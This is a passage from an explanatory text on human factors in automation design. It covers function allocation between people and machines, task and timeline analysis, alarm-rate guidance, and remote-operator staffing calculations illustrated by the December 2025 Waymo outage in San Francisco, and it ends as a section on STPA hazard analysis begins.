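*Adaptive Automation* (O’Hara and Higgins, 2020) summarises, for the US nuclear regulator, the usual steps for dividing work, as set out in an international standard published in 2000. The team lists the functions and how well each must be performed. It first allocates any that the law assigns to a person or a machine. It allocates the rest by comparing what people and machines can do, drawing on experience with similar systems. It then checks that the functions left to people make "challenging, interesting and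 satisfying jobs", evaluates the whole arrangement, and reallocates functions if necessary.

In a method from NRC research in the 1980s, the design team rates how well a person and a machine would each perform a function. If only one would do it well, the team assigns the function to that one. If both would, the team chooses the better one, or decides on other grounds if they would perform about equally well. If neither would do it acceptably, the team must redesign the function.

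Imagine a small electric ferry that carries passengers across a harbour with no crew on board, while an operator ashore supervises it through cameras. The hardest part of the crossing is the last two minutes, when the ferry approaches the quay. A first attempt at allocation might look like this:

| Function | Constraint or comparison | First allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Steer and slow the ferry alongside | The machine is more precise, and video delay handicaps a remote operator | Machine |
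| Stop for a swimmer close ahead | A person would have too little time | Machine |
| Judge whether the berth is clear | The machine sees better in the dark, but a person can better tell whether children on the quay are about to jump in | Both |
| Open the gate | Suppose the maritime authority requires a person to approve it | Operator |
| Help a passenger who has fallen | Neither the machine nor a person ashore can do it | Redesign |

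The second row follows from how little time there is to react. If the ferry approaches at 2 metres per second and needs 10 metres to stop, it must begin stopping within 2.5 seconds of a swimmer surfacing 15 metres ahead. Delay in the video link could use up one of those seconds, and the operator may be looking at another ferry.

The last row changes the staffing plan. The company could put a host on board, station someone at each quay, or accept that the route needs a crew. It should know this before it promises savings on wages.

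The team then has to review all the tasks allocated to each person together. The operator judges the berth, approves the gate, talks to passengers, and presumably docks the ferry by hand if the automatic system fails. With one ferry, the job is mostly waiting. If the operator instead has three ferries, each arriving every ten minutes on its own timetable, at least two will be approaching at once for about 10 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8³ − 3 × 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.104), or about six minutes in every hour. The company could stagger the timetable, but one delay would upset it. A more robust solution is for each ferry to wait off the quay until the operator approves its approach.

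Docking by hand is the kind of leftover task Bainbridge warned about. The team could follow her advice and have operators dock by hand on every shift, or it could drop the task and have the ferry return to open water and wait for a boat.

Each change affects the rest of the list. A host hired to help passengers could also judge the berth and open the gate, but the remote operator might then have too little to do. According to *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024), Roth and colleagues concluded in 2019 that allocation is essentially a search through such trade-offs, including how people divide work among themselves. The FAA's 2003 design standard for automation recommends trying several allocations in realistic simulations of the whole system, because the best arrangement for one task may not be the best overall.

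### Fitts's list and the leftovers

The comparison step goes back to Fitts (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, edited this report by ten psychologists for the board that was planning America's air traffic control. Its summary of what people and machines do better became known as Fitts's list:

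| People surpassed machines at | Machines surpassed people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly and then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
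| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Taken literally, the list implies that each function should go to the person or the machine, whichever does it better, but Fitts and his colleagues wrote only about "present-day machines" and said they could not foresee what engineers might build. Some entries are now out of date, since software routinely recognises patterns and generalises from examples. A team that copied the 1951 list would give people some work that machines now do better.

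The rest of the report has aged better than the list. It concluded that people are poor monitors and that machines should generally monitor people. The railways already worked this way, with men keeping the traffic moving and automatic equipment guarding against collisions. The report said human tasks should be active and interesting, and warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose their skill. It also argued that nobody can take over sensibly in an emergency unless they have understood the traffic for a short time beforehand. Bainbridge made similar points 32 years later.

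The psychologists also saw that equipment can change a job unintentionally. Air traffic control centres had installed new boards for tracking flights, and in most centres the assistant could no longer see what the controller was doing. Assistants therefore learned little on the job, and the authorities faced having to set up special schools for controllers.

Later versions of the list added numerical scores. On a 1999 US Department of Defense worksheet, the analyst scores the operator and the machine against several weighted criteria and adds up the results. If the totals are close, the operator and machine share the function. Adding scores can hide a fatal weakness. An operator who scores 5 for judgement, 5 for flexibility and 0 for speed outscores a machine that scores 3 for each, even when the function depends on speed, such as stopping for a swimmer.

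Many teams never compare people with machines and just automate what they can, leaving people the rest, as Bainbridge complained. O'Hara and Higgins note that saving on staff is one motive for automating more, since wages are the largest expense in running a typical nuclear plant.

Leftover jobs can be hard to spot. *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Frizell and Weir, 2024) gives the example of a warship team in which each operator controls one subtask. The navy automates two of the subtasks and, to save a post, has one person look after both. That person now has a monitoring job that nobody decided to create. The same thing happens when designers define a task too narrowly. If automatic docking ends when the ferry touches the quay, somebody still has to check that the gate lines up with the ramp, even though the docking is advertised as fully automatic.

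### Levels of automation

A person and a machine can share a function in many ways, although Fitts's list treats allocation as a choice between them. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation. In the version that the FAA reproduces, the computer offers no help at the lowest level. As the levels rise, it first lists the options, then narrows them down, then suggests one. At higher levels, it acts only if the operator approves, then acts unless the operator vetoes it in time, then acts and reports afterwards. At the highest level, it acts on its own.

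The step from approval to veto matters most for the ferry. The two designs could have almost identical screens but behave differently when the operator is distracted. A ferry that needs approval to approach the quay waits, while one that gives the operator ten seconds to veto the approach goes ahead.

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added that automation can help at four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The ferry might gather information and steer with almost no human help, but only suggest whether the berth is clear. This matches the FAA's advice that, for uncertain and risky tasks, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred choice.

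Other industries have shortened the scale. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) uses five levels for nuclear plants: manual operation, shared operation, operation by consent, operation by exception, and autonomous operation. In adaptive automation, the level changes while the system is running, for instance when the operator becomes overloaded. O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive automation generally improved performance in the limited research available, but that none of the guidance explained when to choose it. Changing the level also makes it harder for operators to keep track of what they are responsible for, a problem also seen on the McCain's bridge. NRC guidance therefore calls for a warning before the automation changes level by itself and a confirmation afterwards.

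Many researchers also hoped that levels of automation would predict performance. The usual prediction is that more automation improves routine work and reduces workload, but leaves people less aware of the situation and less able to cope when the automation fails. If this prediction were reliable, a team could choose a level and know roughly what it would gain and lose.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the prediction holds for complex work. They re-examined 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues had pooled in 2014 and found that only four had used anyone other than students. They added their own experiment to those four, with licensed nuclear operators working in a full simulator of their control room. At higher levels of automation, routine performance was better in one of the five studies, worse in another,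 and not clearly different in three. The nuclear operators were more aware of the situation at higher levels, the opposite of the prediction.

These results leave the prediction unproven for skilled professionals, but they do not show that it is false. "No clear difference" means only that a study found no statistically significant difference, and studies of professionals are often too small to detect moderate effects. Only one of the five studies, with air traffic controllers, measured how well people performed after taking back control. It found no effect, but one study is weak evidence on the question that matters most for safety.

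Practical experience also counts against rigid scales of automation. Several airlines based their policies on such a scale, then abandoned it because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

David Kaber, whose article Jamieson and Skraaning were answering, accepts that the predictions are imprecise. He wants researchers to refine the levels, which he considers handy and the best guidance available. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep a model that predicts poorly. Kaber also points to the six-level scale that the car industry has adopted. But that scale does not cover automatic emergency braking, so Uber's test car would have had the same level whether or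 not Uber had switched off the Volvo's own braking.

Kaber makes a stronger case for using levels-of-automation scales to describe systems than for using them to make predictions. The scales give a project team words for the difference between approval and veto, but the team has to test its operators to find out how they will perform at either level.

### Does automation replace work or change it?

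Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject dividing work by what people and machines each do better. Their title plays on a nickname for Fitts's list, "men are better at, machines are better at". They argue that asking who does what treats a machine as a substitute that can take over one piece of work and leave the rest unchanged. In practice, automation transforms the work, and people have to adapt their skills and routines. They would rather ask how to make people and automation "get along together".

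Automatic docking illustrates their point. It relieves the operator of steering but adds new tasks, such as learning which winds and tides the software handles poorly and noticing when it is about to disengage. A table that divides the old job's tasks between person and machine would omit these new ones.

Coordination can take a lot of time even without automation. Miller and Funk found that about a third of military helicopter crews' activity was coordination, such as stating intentions and confirming who was doing what. They gave the crews' computer assistant a display that showed its estimate of the current tasks and let the crew correct it. Eight pilots tried it in a simulator. Most rated it very useful and reported a lower workload, but they did not think they had performed better overall.

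*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) is the best-known defence of the list. A 1997 review had found that Fitts's list and its variants were still the most widely used allocation technique. De Winter and Dodou think this is because the list works as a scientific theory. They argue that it is simple, plausible and easy to understand, fits what is known about people, describes how designers actually automate, and applies to systems that did not exist in 1951. They accept that it omits motivation, cost, organisation and much else, but say that every useful theory leaves things out.

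They also criticise the alternatives, arguing that theories about teamwork between people and machines offer broad insight but are hard to test and do not tell a designer whether to automate a particular function. Gavan Lintern, another researcher they cite, says that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously propose abandoning function allocation.

An older objection came from Nehemiah Jordan, who argued in 1963 that anyone who can describe a human function in the terms used for machines can build a machine to do it better, so comparing people with machines will eventually lead designers to leave people out. De Winter and Dodou answer that the human strengths on Fitts's list include abilities, such as judgement and induction, that nobody could describe mechanically. That answer has weakened as machines have acquired some of these abilities. Fitts had come close to Jordan's view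 by 1962, when he called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

A later critique, *The ironies of human factors*, adds that the comparison encouraged engineers to try to make people perform as reliably as machines. Later readers are partly at fault for this, because the foreword to Fitts's report had warned against relying only on a machine model of human behaviour.

Lintern's point is sound, because the ferry's control software must either steer or leave the steering to someone, however good the teamwork is. De Winter and Dodou also defend the list, but they concede that it is not meant to guide engineering. They say that, as a theory, it explains allocation decisions designers have already made. Designers who automate everything they can and leave people the rest also fit the theory, so its accuracy as a description does not make it good advice. Dekker and Woods are right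 that the comparison cannot be the last step, which is why the check on each person's job matters so much.

### Mapping who depends on whom

Coactive design tries to turn the idea of teamwork into a procedure. Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed it for robots and described it in a 2014 article, *Coactive Design*. The design team breaks each task down into the abilities it requires. For each ability, the team rates whether the person or machine doing the task could manage alone, could manage but not reliably, would need help, or could not do it at all. It then rates whether another person or machine could help, and whether that help would be essential or would only make the work faster or more reliable.

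Every useful form of help between the operator and the machine becomes a design requirement. Suppose the ferry's software can detect kayaks but misses some when the sun is low, and the operator could spot them. The operator must then be able to see what the software has detected, predict when it is likely to miss kayaks, and point out one it has missed. Johnson and colleagues call these requirements observability, predictability and directability. Using Fitts's list to assign detection to either the operator or the software would have produced none of these requirements. Uber's test operator in Tempe apparently lacked observability.

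Johnson's team used the approach to design its winning entry in a simulated disaster-response contest held in 2013 by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The win shows that skilled engineers can use the method on a demanding project, but not how much the method contributed, since the rival teams differed in many other ways. The tables also grow quickly as a team adds tasks and people, and most systems have several of both. Palanque points out in *A Groupware and Automation Design Perspective on HumanS-AutomationS Teaming* that research on teamwork between people and machines has mainly considered one operator with one automated system.

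### Responsibility without the means to act

An allocation can look sensible in a table and still fail because the person assigned a task cannot do it. Suppose the table entry is "Operator: monitor the berth", which makes the ferry's operator responsible for keeping the berth clear. If no camera covers the corner beside the ramp, the operator will learn about a swimmer there only after the ferry has hit the swimmer. If the operator can see a crowd pushing towards the edge of the quay but needs the traffic manager's permission to delay an arrival, the ferry will have docked by the time permission comes.

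Fitts and his colleagues proposed that the best-informed person should usually make the decision, close to where the information arises. Under the FAA's standard, automation must also not remove the user from command, because the user is ultimately responsible for the task. O'Hara and colleagues agree that people should be able to redirect, stop or take over from the automation, but they allow it to act first where people could not respond reliably in time, as in the emergency shutdown of a reactor. In such cases, responsibility has to move with the function. A company cannot fairly blame the ferry's operator for failing to stop within 2.5 seconds if it gave that function to the machine because the operator would not have had enough time.

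Frizell and Weir go further and advise designers of warships to avoid putting a machine in control while a person must monitor it or step in at short notice. They would either keep the operator in control or automate the task completely and accept that the automation will occasionally fail. This advice makes sense in battle, where damage could force a sudden handover in the worst conditions. It is stricter than necessary for a ferry that can stop and wait while the operator works out what is wrong.

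A project team can test an allocation by completing two sentences for each function, once for normal operation and once for each important failure:

> If ____ happens, ____ will know it from ____, will have ____ seconds to act, can ____ without asking permission, and last practised this ____. If nobody acts, the system will ____.

If nobody can fill in a blank, the specification is incomplete. If an answer would require more than a competent person could manage, the team has specified the role wrongly and must change the allocation, the equipment or the staffing. "The operator" is too vague an answer for the second blank if two people are on duty. The number of seconds is a guess until task analysis or a trial supports it.

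Uber could have completed the sentences before its crash in Tempe as follows. If a pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk, the operator will see them by watching the road and will have a few seconds to act. The operator can brake without asking permission and last practised this response on a closed course. Those answers look acceptable for an attentive driver. But if nobody acts, the car may hit the pedestrian at close to full speed, and that risk was reason enough to leave the Volvo's automatic braking on.

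## How can an operator's tasks and workload be worked out before the system exists?

After a project team divides the work between people and machines, it has to find out whether people can do the jobs assigned to them. In task analysis, the team breaks an operator's work into steps and identifies what each step needs and how it can go wrong. The team then estimates the workload from how long the steps take and how often they come up. This work can start at the concept stage, but the results depend on assumptions about a job that nobody does yet.

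### Breaking a job into steps

The British psychologists John Annett and Keith Duncan developed hierarchical task analysis in the 1960s. The analyst splits a goal into smaller goals, then splits those again, and writes a plan for each level that gives the order of the steps and the conditions for starting, repeating or skipping them. The analyst stops splitting a goal when a mistake in it would be very unlikely or would do little harm, and then asks people who do similar work what is missing.

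For the imaginary pump station, the top level might look like this:

> Goal: deal with a suspected leak.
> 1. Notice the alarm.
> 2. Judge whether the leak is real.
> 3. Stop the pumps.
> 4. Close the outlet valve.
> 5. Send someone to the site.
>
> Plan: do 1, then 2. If the leak is real, or if two minutes pass without an answer, do 3, 4 and 5 in order. If the alarm is false, report the sensor.

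Step 2 would split further into comparing the flow at the two ends of the pipe, looking at the pressure over the last hour, and checking whether a maintenance crew is at work. The plan matters as much as the steps, because the company can't write "if two minutes pass without an answer" without deciding that an operator who is unsure should stop a customer's delivery.

Safety-critical task analysis focuses on tasks in which a mistake could cause a major accident or let one happen. The team lists the main hazards and picks out the tasks that could start, prevent or limit each one. It breaks those tasks into steps and asks how a person could get each step wrong, for instance by leaving it out, doing it too late or doing it to the wrong equipment. It also looks for conditions that make errors more likely, such as night work or two displays that look alike. Then it changes the design, preferably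 so that the error cannot happen, and otherwise so that somebody notices it in time.

| Step | Information needed | Possible error | Consequence | Design response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | Which station, and how urgent | Operator misses it among other alarms | Fuel keeps escaping | Give leak alarms their own sound; stop the pumps automatically if nobody responds |
| Judge whether the leak is real | Flow at both ends of the pipe, recent pressure, work under way on site | Operator blames a faulty sensor | Pumps keep feeding a broken pipe | Add a second type of sensor; show both flows side by side |
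| Stop the pumps | Whether each pump is actually running | Operator stops the pumps at another station | The leak continues and another delivery stops | Show the station's name on the button; measure the motor current |
| Close the outlet valve | The valve's real position | Operator assumes it closed because the command went out | The tank drains through the leak | Fit a motor and a position sensor |
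| Send someone | Who is on call, how far away, and what they may do | Operator calls a technician who may not isolate the pipe | Nobody makes the site safe for hours | Put night call-outs and authority in the maintenance contract |

The fourth row could change the project's budget. If the company had planned to automate the pumps but leave the valves manual, the analysis would show that the remote operator cannot complete the response. Finding this out takes an afternoon at the concept stage, but after construction the company would have to buy and fit valve motors on a working fuel site.

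Johnsen and Park want project teams to base displays, procedures, training and responsibilities on safety-critical task analysis. They also point out that the international standards for control centres and human-centred design seldom name practical techniques for the activities they require. A company can therefore follow a standard's phases and still produce a thin analysis.

### Is there enough time?

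A timeline analysis compares the time available with the time the operator needs to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. The time available runs from the start of the hazard, not from the alarm, until acting no longer helps.

Suppose the leak releases 10 cubic metres of fuel a minute until the valve has closed, and the drainage pit holds 60 cubic metres before fuel reaches a river. The valve must therefore close within six minutes of the leak starting to keep fuel out of the river.

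| Stage | Typical time (minutes) | Slow time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor detects the leak | 0.5 | 1 |
| Operator notices the alarm | 0.5 | 2 |
| Operator works out that the leak is real | 2 | 5 |
| Operator decides to stop | 0.5 | 2 |
| Operator acts and the valve closes | 1.5 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 12 |

A team that looked only at the typical times would conclude that the operator can cope, with a minute to spare. The slow total overstates the problem, because the stages will rarely all be slow on the same night. But a slow diagnosis alone would bring the total to eight minutes, and a bored operator at 3 a.m. may well be slow at diagnosis. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds shows the danger of basing a safety assessment on a prompt response.

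The company could dig a larger pit, which would give the operator another minute for every extra 10 cubic metres. It could also let the operator stop a delivery without telephoning anyone, or have the pumps stop and the valve close automatically and leave the operator to decide whether to restart. Automatic shutdown is the safest of these options, and Bainbridge advised it for processes that are cheap to stop.

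A timeline also shows when two tasks need the same person at once, but not how hard the work feels. To measure that, human factors specialists often use NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which people who have just done a task rate its mental demands, time pressure, frustration and three other aspects. Someone therefore has to do the task first, even if only on a mock-up. Johnsen and Park want teams to assess boredom as well as overload.

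### Where the rules of thumb come from

Early in a project, teams often have no measured times and fall back on published figures. The best known come from EEMUA 191, an alarm guide by a British association of industrial equipment users. The guide, whose fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), draws heavily on research done for HSE in the 1990s. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, it recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The same page quotes a count of 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift at an Esso plant, nearly 120 times the recommended maximum for steady operation.

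Experiments suggest that people can respond to alarms much faster than this. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes how the Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of operating companies and automation vendors, tested the figures. Performance was the same at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, and alarms began to queue at 20, according to Control Design's *How to Build a Better Operator*. In hour-long runs, serious queues appeared only at 30. Control Global's *How to Build a Better Operator* adds that professional operators did little better than students at ten alarms but were twice as fast at 20.

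Uhack's (2010) thesis on pipeline control rooms likewise found that performance dropped severely between 10 and 20 alarms per 10 minutes. An article on that research, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, recommends a limit of one alarm a minute, ten times EEMUA's steady rate.

These results are better evidence than custom, but they don't show that EEMUA's steady rate is too strict. The experiments measured how quickly and accurately people dealt with alarms over periods of up to an hour. An operator on a 12-hour shift has other work to do, and one real alarm can take half an hour to understand. The companies in the consortium also stand to save money if the limit rises. The experiments support a ceiling of about ten alarms in ten minutes for a short burst, but provide little evidence about a whole shift.

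Johnsen and Park propose a more general rule that an operator typically needs two to ten minutes to handle an unexpected situation. They derive the ten minutes from EEMUA 191, reasoning that six important alarms an hour leave ten minutes for each. But six alarms an hour is a limit on workload and doesn't show how long an operator needs to handle one alarm, which could be less than ten minutes.

The two-minute figure comes mainly from US Airways Flight 1549, which lost both engines after hitting birds in 2009. Its experienced pilots took about two minutes to decide to land on the Hudson River, and Johnsen and colleagues treat this in *CRIOP* as an exceptional minimum for decisions under pressure. One flight cannot establish a minimum, and the captain took over the controls within seconds of the bird strike. Johnsen and Park also mention that radar plotting aids on ships need one to three minutes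 to identify a problem, but that time depends partly on the equipment. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the lower end of the range at three minutes.

The range is still useful for screening a concept, and it is about right for diagnosis, as opposed to a rehearsed reaction. The Lion Air crew that landed safely needed nearly four minutes to find the answer. If a concept leaves an operator less than ten minutes to work out an unfamiliar fault, the team should have to show that real operators can do it. If it leaves less than two minutes, the system should normally make itself safe.

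### How many operators do 200 vehicles need?

The workload of a group of operators depends on how often the machines need help and how long each request takes. Suppose a company runs 200 driverless vehicles, each vehicle needs help from a remote operator once every two hours on average, and each request takes two minutes to answer. The fleet then generates 100 requests an hour, or 200 minutes of work, which keeps an average of 3.3 operators busy. Five operators are therefore enough to keep the queue from growing indefinitely.

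Some vehicles will still have to wait, because requests arrive irregularly. Call centres estimate how many with the Erlang C formula, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies to remote operators. If *A* is the average number of busy operators and *N* is the number on duty, the probability of having to wait is *W* / (*S* + *W*). Here *W* = (*A*ᴺ / *N*!) × *N* / (*N* − *A*), and *S* is the sum of *A*ᵏ / *k*! for every *k* from 0 to *N* − 1. For this fleet, it gives the following:

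| Operators on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average delay for those that wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 72 seconds |
| 6 | 15% | 45 seconds |
| 7 | 6% | 33 seconds |
| 8 | 2% | 26 seconds |

Whether five is enough depends on where the vehicles wait. A 72-second delay hardly matters at the kerb but matters a great deal in the middle of a junction. Some requests cannot wait at all. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) considers remote supervisors who must start watching a car the moment it begins to merge with other traffic. For requests like these, the company has to choose an acceptable risk that everyone is busy, then find the smallest team that stays within it. For this fleet, a risk of one in a hundred would require nine people on duty instead of five. Filling one seat around the clock takes at least four people on 40-hour weeks, before holidays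 and sickness.

Now suppose a power cut knocks out the traffic lights and each vehicle sends six requests for help an hour. That makes 1,200 requests an hour, enough work for 40 operators. Five operators can answer only 150 of them, so the backlog grows by 1,050 requests an hour.

The queue's growth would soon slow, because a vehicle that has stopped to wait makes no further requests. Half of the fleet would be stationary within about nine minutes. Eventually only about 25 vehicles would be moving at any moment, since 25 vehicles each making six requests an hour produce the 150 requests an hour that five people can answer. Each request would then take about 70 minutes to be answered.

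Hiring more people is a poor remedy because no company will pay 35 extra operators to sit idle until the next power cut. Faster answers wouldn't be enough either, since the original five operators would have no time to spare even if they answered every request in 15 seconds. The company has to reduce the number of requests. It could let the vehicles cross dark junctions without asking an operator, apply one operator's answer to every vehicle in the area, or take vehicles off the road as soon as requests start to rise. Each option changes how work is divided between operator and machine, so the company should choose one before it settles the design.

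Goodall had estimated that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if each car needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours. In 2024, while writing about governments that might halt driverless cars in an emergency, he warned about many cars needing help at once. Boston alone has about 147,000 vehicles on the road at any moment, and if they all needed a remote driver at the same time, there would be too few operators in the whole country to serve them.

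The formula also assumes that requests are independent, but in a power cut they are not. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, developed staffing methods for requests that arrive in large batches, but their batches came from a single uncertain car sending many simulated situations to a pool of operators at once. They concluded that remote support was already much more efficient than a safety driver in every car. That may be true on an ordinary day, but safety drivers would also have kept the fleet moving in a power cut.

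The least certain number in the calculation is how often vehicles ask for help. Goodall's rate, based on disengagements of Waymo's test cars in California in 2018, is about 200 times lower than the rate assumed here. A disengagement is a different event from a request for advice, and the size of the gap shows that the result depends heavily on which event is counted. Outsiders cannot determine the actual rate because seven American companies refused to disclose theirs when a senator asked in 2026, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

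### Waymo's stalled cars

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo was running driverless taxis. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and then wait for the answer.

Waymo (2026) told its California regulator that the first few hours caused no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, answers slowed down, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a stop in which a car could not proceed without help.

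*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a hearing summary by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the filing counts stops rather than cars, with about two stops per car. Waymo also says that some stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that in over 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself.

The rest needed people to move them. According to SFCTA, staff or emergency crews had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, and one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and in one case emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A staffing plan that treated the hotline as a separate job would have missed the surge's effect on it.

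Waymo's explanation closely resembles the example of the imaginary fleet. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment and was refining them "to match our current scale". The checks had worked in smaller outages. With a few dozen cars, a handful of people could answer every question a power cut produced, but the number of questions grew with the fleet.

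The numbers are harder to compare, because Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how long each took. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000. That is one for every 43 cars, close to the imaginary company's one for every 40. If each request took two minutes, 70 assistants could answer 2,100 an hour, and the 829 cars in San Francisco would have exceeded that once each sent more than about 2.5 requests an hour. This comparison is rough, because the 829 cars were not all in the city at once and staffing in December may have been different.

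Fortune (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" and not a software failure. That distinction isn't clear-cut, because Waymo's managers could have suspended the service sooner, but the software created the demand on operators by making the cars stop and ask for help. Answering faster might not have been enough either, because some robotaxis were blocking others, as the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted at Stanford CIS. Operators who treat each car separately may clear one to move while another is still blocking it.

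Waymo chose to reduce the requests. It can now signal to its cars that they are in a regional outage, so they don't need to request confirmation at dark lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden rises in such requests. Fewer requests reduce operators' workload, but they also mean fewer human checks. Waymo added the check because it was unsure how well its cars would judge a dark junction, and without it nobody can stop a car that misjudges one. As part of its evidence that the cars are ready, the company cites more than 7,000 dark lights crossed that day, but it has not said how many of those crossings a person confirmed.

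### Studying work that nobody does yet

All these methods face an objection from Woods and Dekker (2000), in *Anticipating the effects of technological change*. Analysts can only observe today's work, but the new system will transform it, as the same two researchers argued in criticising Fitts's list. They call this the envisioned world problem. Miller and Feigh (2019), in *Addressing the envisioned world problem*, list its four parts:

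- People involved in the project have different pictures of the future work.
- Every picture leaves out much of what the work will involve.
- The pictures may contradict what research has found about the effects of similar changes.
- Supporters of the system are too confident that it will have the effects they predict, and no others.

The same criticism applies to the pump station's table, because its column of possible errors contains only errors that somebody thought of. An operator who approves 50 nearly identical requests in a row may start approving them without looking, and nobody could have watched that happen before the system existed. The self-driving companies assured Senator Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice from a remote assistant. But the NTSB found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from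 a remote assistant.

One way is to study similar systems. *Predicting system interactions in the design process* (Steiner, Turin and Cornelius, 1999) points out that almost every process has a predecessor, and that its users know its shortcomings. The pump station's attendants could explain how they tell a leak from a faulty gauge, and operators in another company's control room could show how long it takes to do this remotely. A predecessor can also be misleading. Waymo had the best one available, its own service during smaller outages, but the problem did not show up there because it depended on scale.

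Miller and Feigh recommend studying the work before designing the technology. Their own case was a computer aid for the people who support spacewalks. They argue that a job's goals and physical limits usually stay the same when the equipment changes. For example, a team planning for Mars knows that radio messages will take minutes to arrive, so it can build a prototype and have people use it in a simulation with that delay. They cite an American air traffic control project as a warning against starting with the technology. It took 14 years and $5 billion and never went into service. They blame its narrow focus on technology, though a project of that size can fail for many reasons. Their argument is stronger for physical limits than for quantities such as the rate of requests, which depends on the new software.

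Trials with simulators and prototypes can reveal mistakes that no analyst had listed. The designers of the Unified Bridge, a ship's bridge that Johnsen and Park cite as a good example, interviewed and watched crews, tracked their eye movements, and tested prototypes in simulators. The bridge won safety and design awards and satisfied its users, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether it reduced accidents. Simulator results also depend on how realistic the scenario is. Boeing's pilots, for example, coped in a simulator that left out most of the alarms.

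Walking or talking through a scenario costs much less and needs no working equipment. A few people who know the job sit round a table, and someone reads out an event minute by minute and asks what each person sees, does and needs. The HSE (2001) method for assessing control room staffing accepts walk-throughs, simulators and desk-top talk-throughs as ways for operators to practise major accidents. The scenario analysis in *CRIOP* is similar. People at a table respond faster and more calmly than people at work, so these exercises are better at revealing that operators lack information or authority than that they lack time.

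Woods and Dekker's objection rules out precise forecasts, but a rough estimate is often enough to show that a concept fails, because it fails by a wide margin. Even if the estimate of six requests an hour in a power cut were four times too high, the fleet would still need ten operators, and the company would have five. The pump station's timeline has five minutes needed and six available, a margin too small for the team to rely on without running a trial.

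After launch, the company needs to repeat the analysis whenever the software changes, the fleet grows or real figures replace the assumed ones. The imaginary fleet's five operators can keep up until requests reach 0.75 per vehicle per hour, which is only 1.5 times the rate on a normal day. A supervisor could monitor the request rate and start sending vehicles to park when it passes 0.6.

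## How can a concept be checked for hazards before design begins?

Task analysis begins with a list of the operator's tasks, so it can overlook a danger that arises between two people's jobs or a command that nobody thought to list. Two methods can find such dangers while a system is still a concept. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed, analysts go through the commands that people and machines will give and work out when each would be dangerous. In CRIOP, the Norwegian method for control rooms, operators, engineers and managers meet to answer a checklist and talk through a few emergencies.

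### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Engineers have traditionally identified hazards by looking for failures. In failure modes and effects analysis, they take each component in turn and trace what happens if it fails. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the failures that could combine to produce it. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they consider deviations from the intended process, such as too much flow or none. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, accept that these methods suited the electromechanical systems of the past, but argue that complex, software-heavy systems can cause accidents even when every part does what its designers intended.

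Their simplest example comes from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When the ferries moved, the device disabled the rental cars on board, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

The same thing can happen to an operator, as it did when a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in 2012. The aircraft touched down so softly, in a crosswind, that the switches sensing weight on the wheels did not activate, which kept the thrust reversers from deploying. The pilots assumed the reversers had deployed as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

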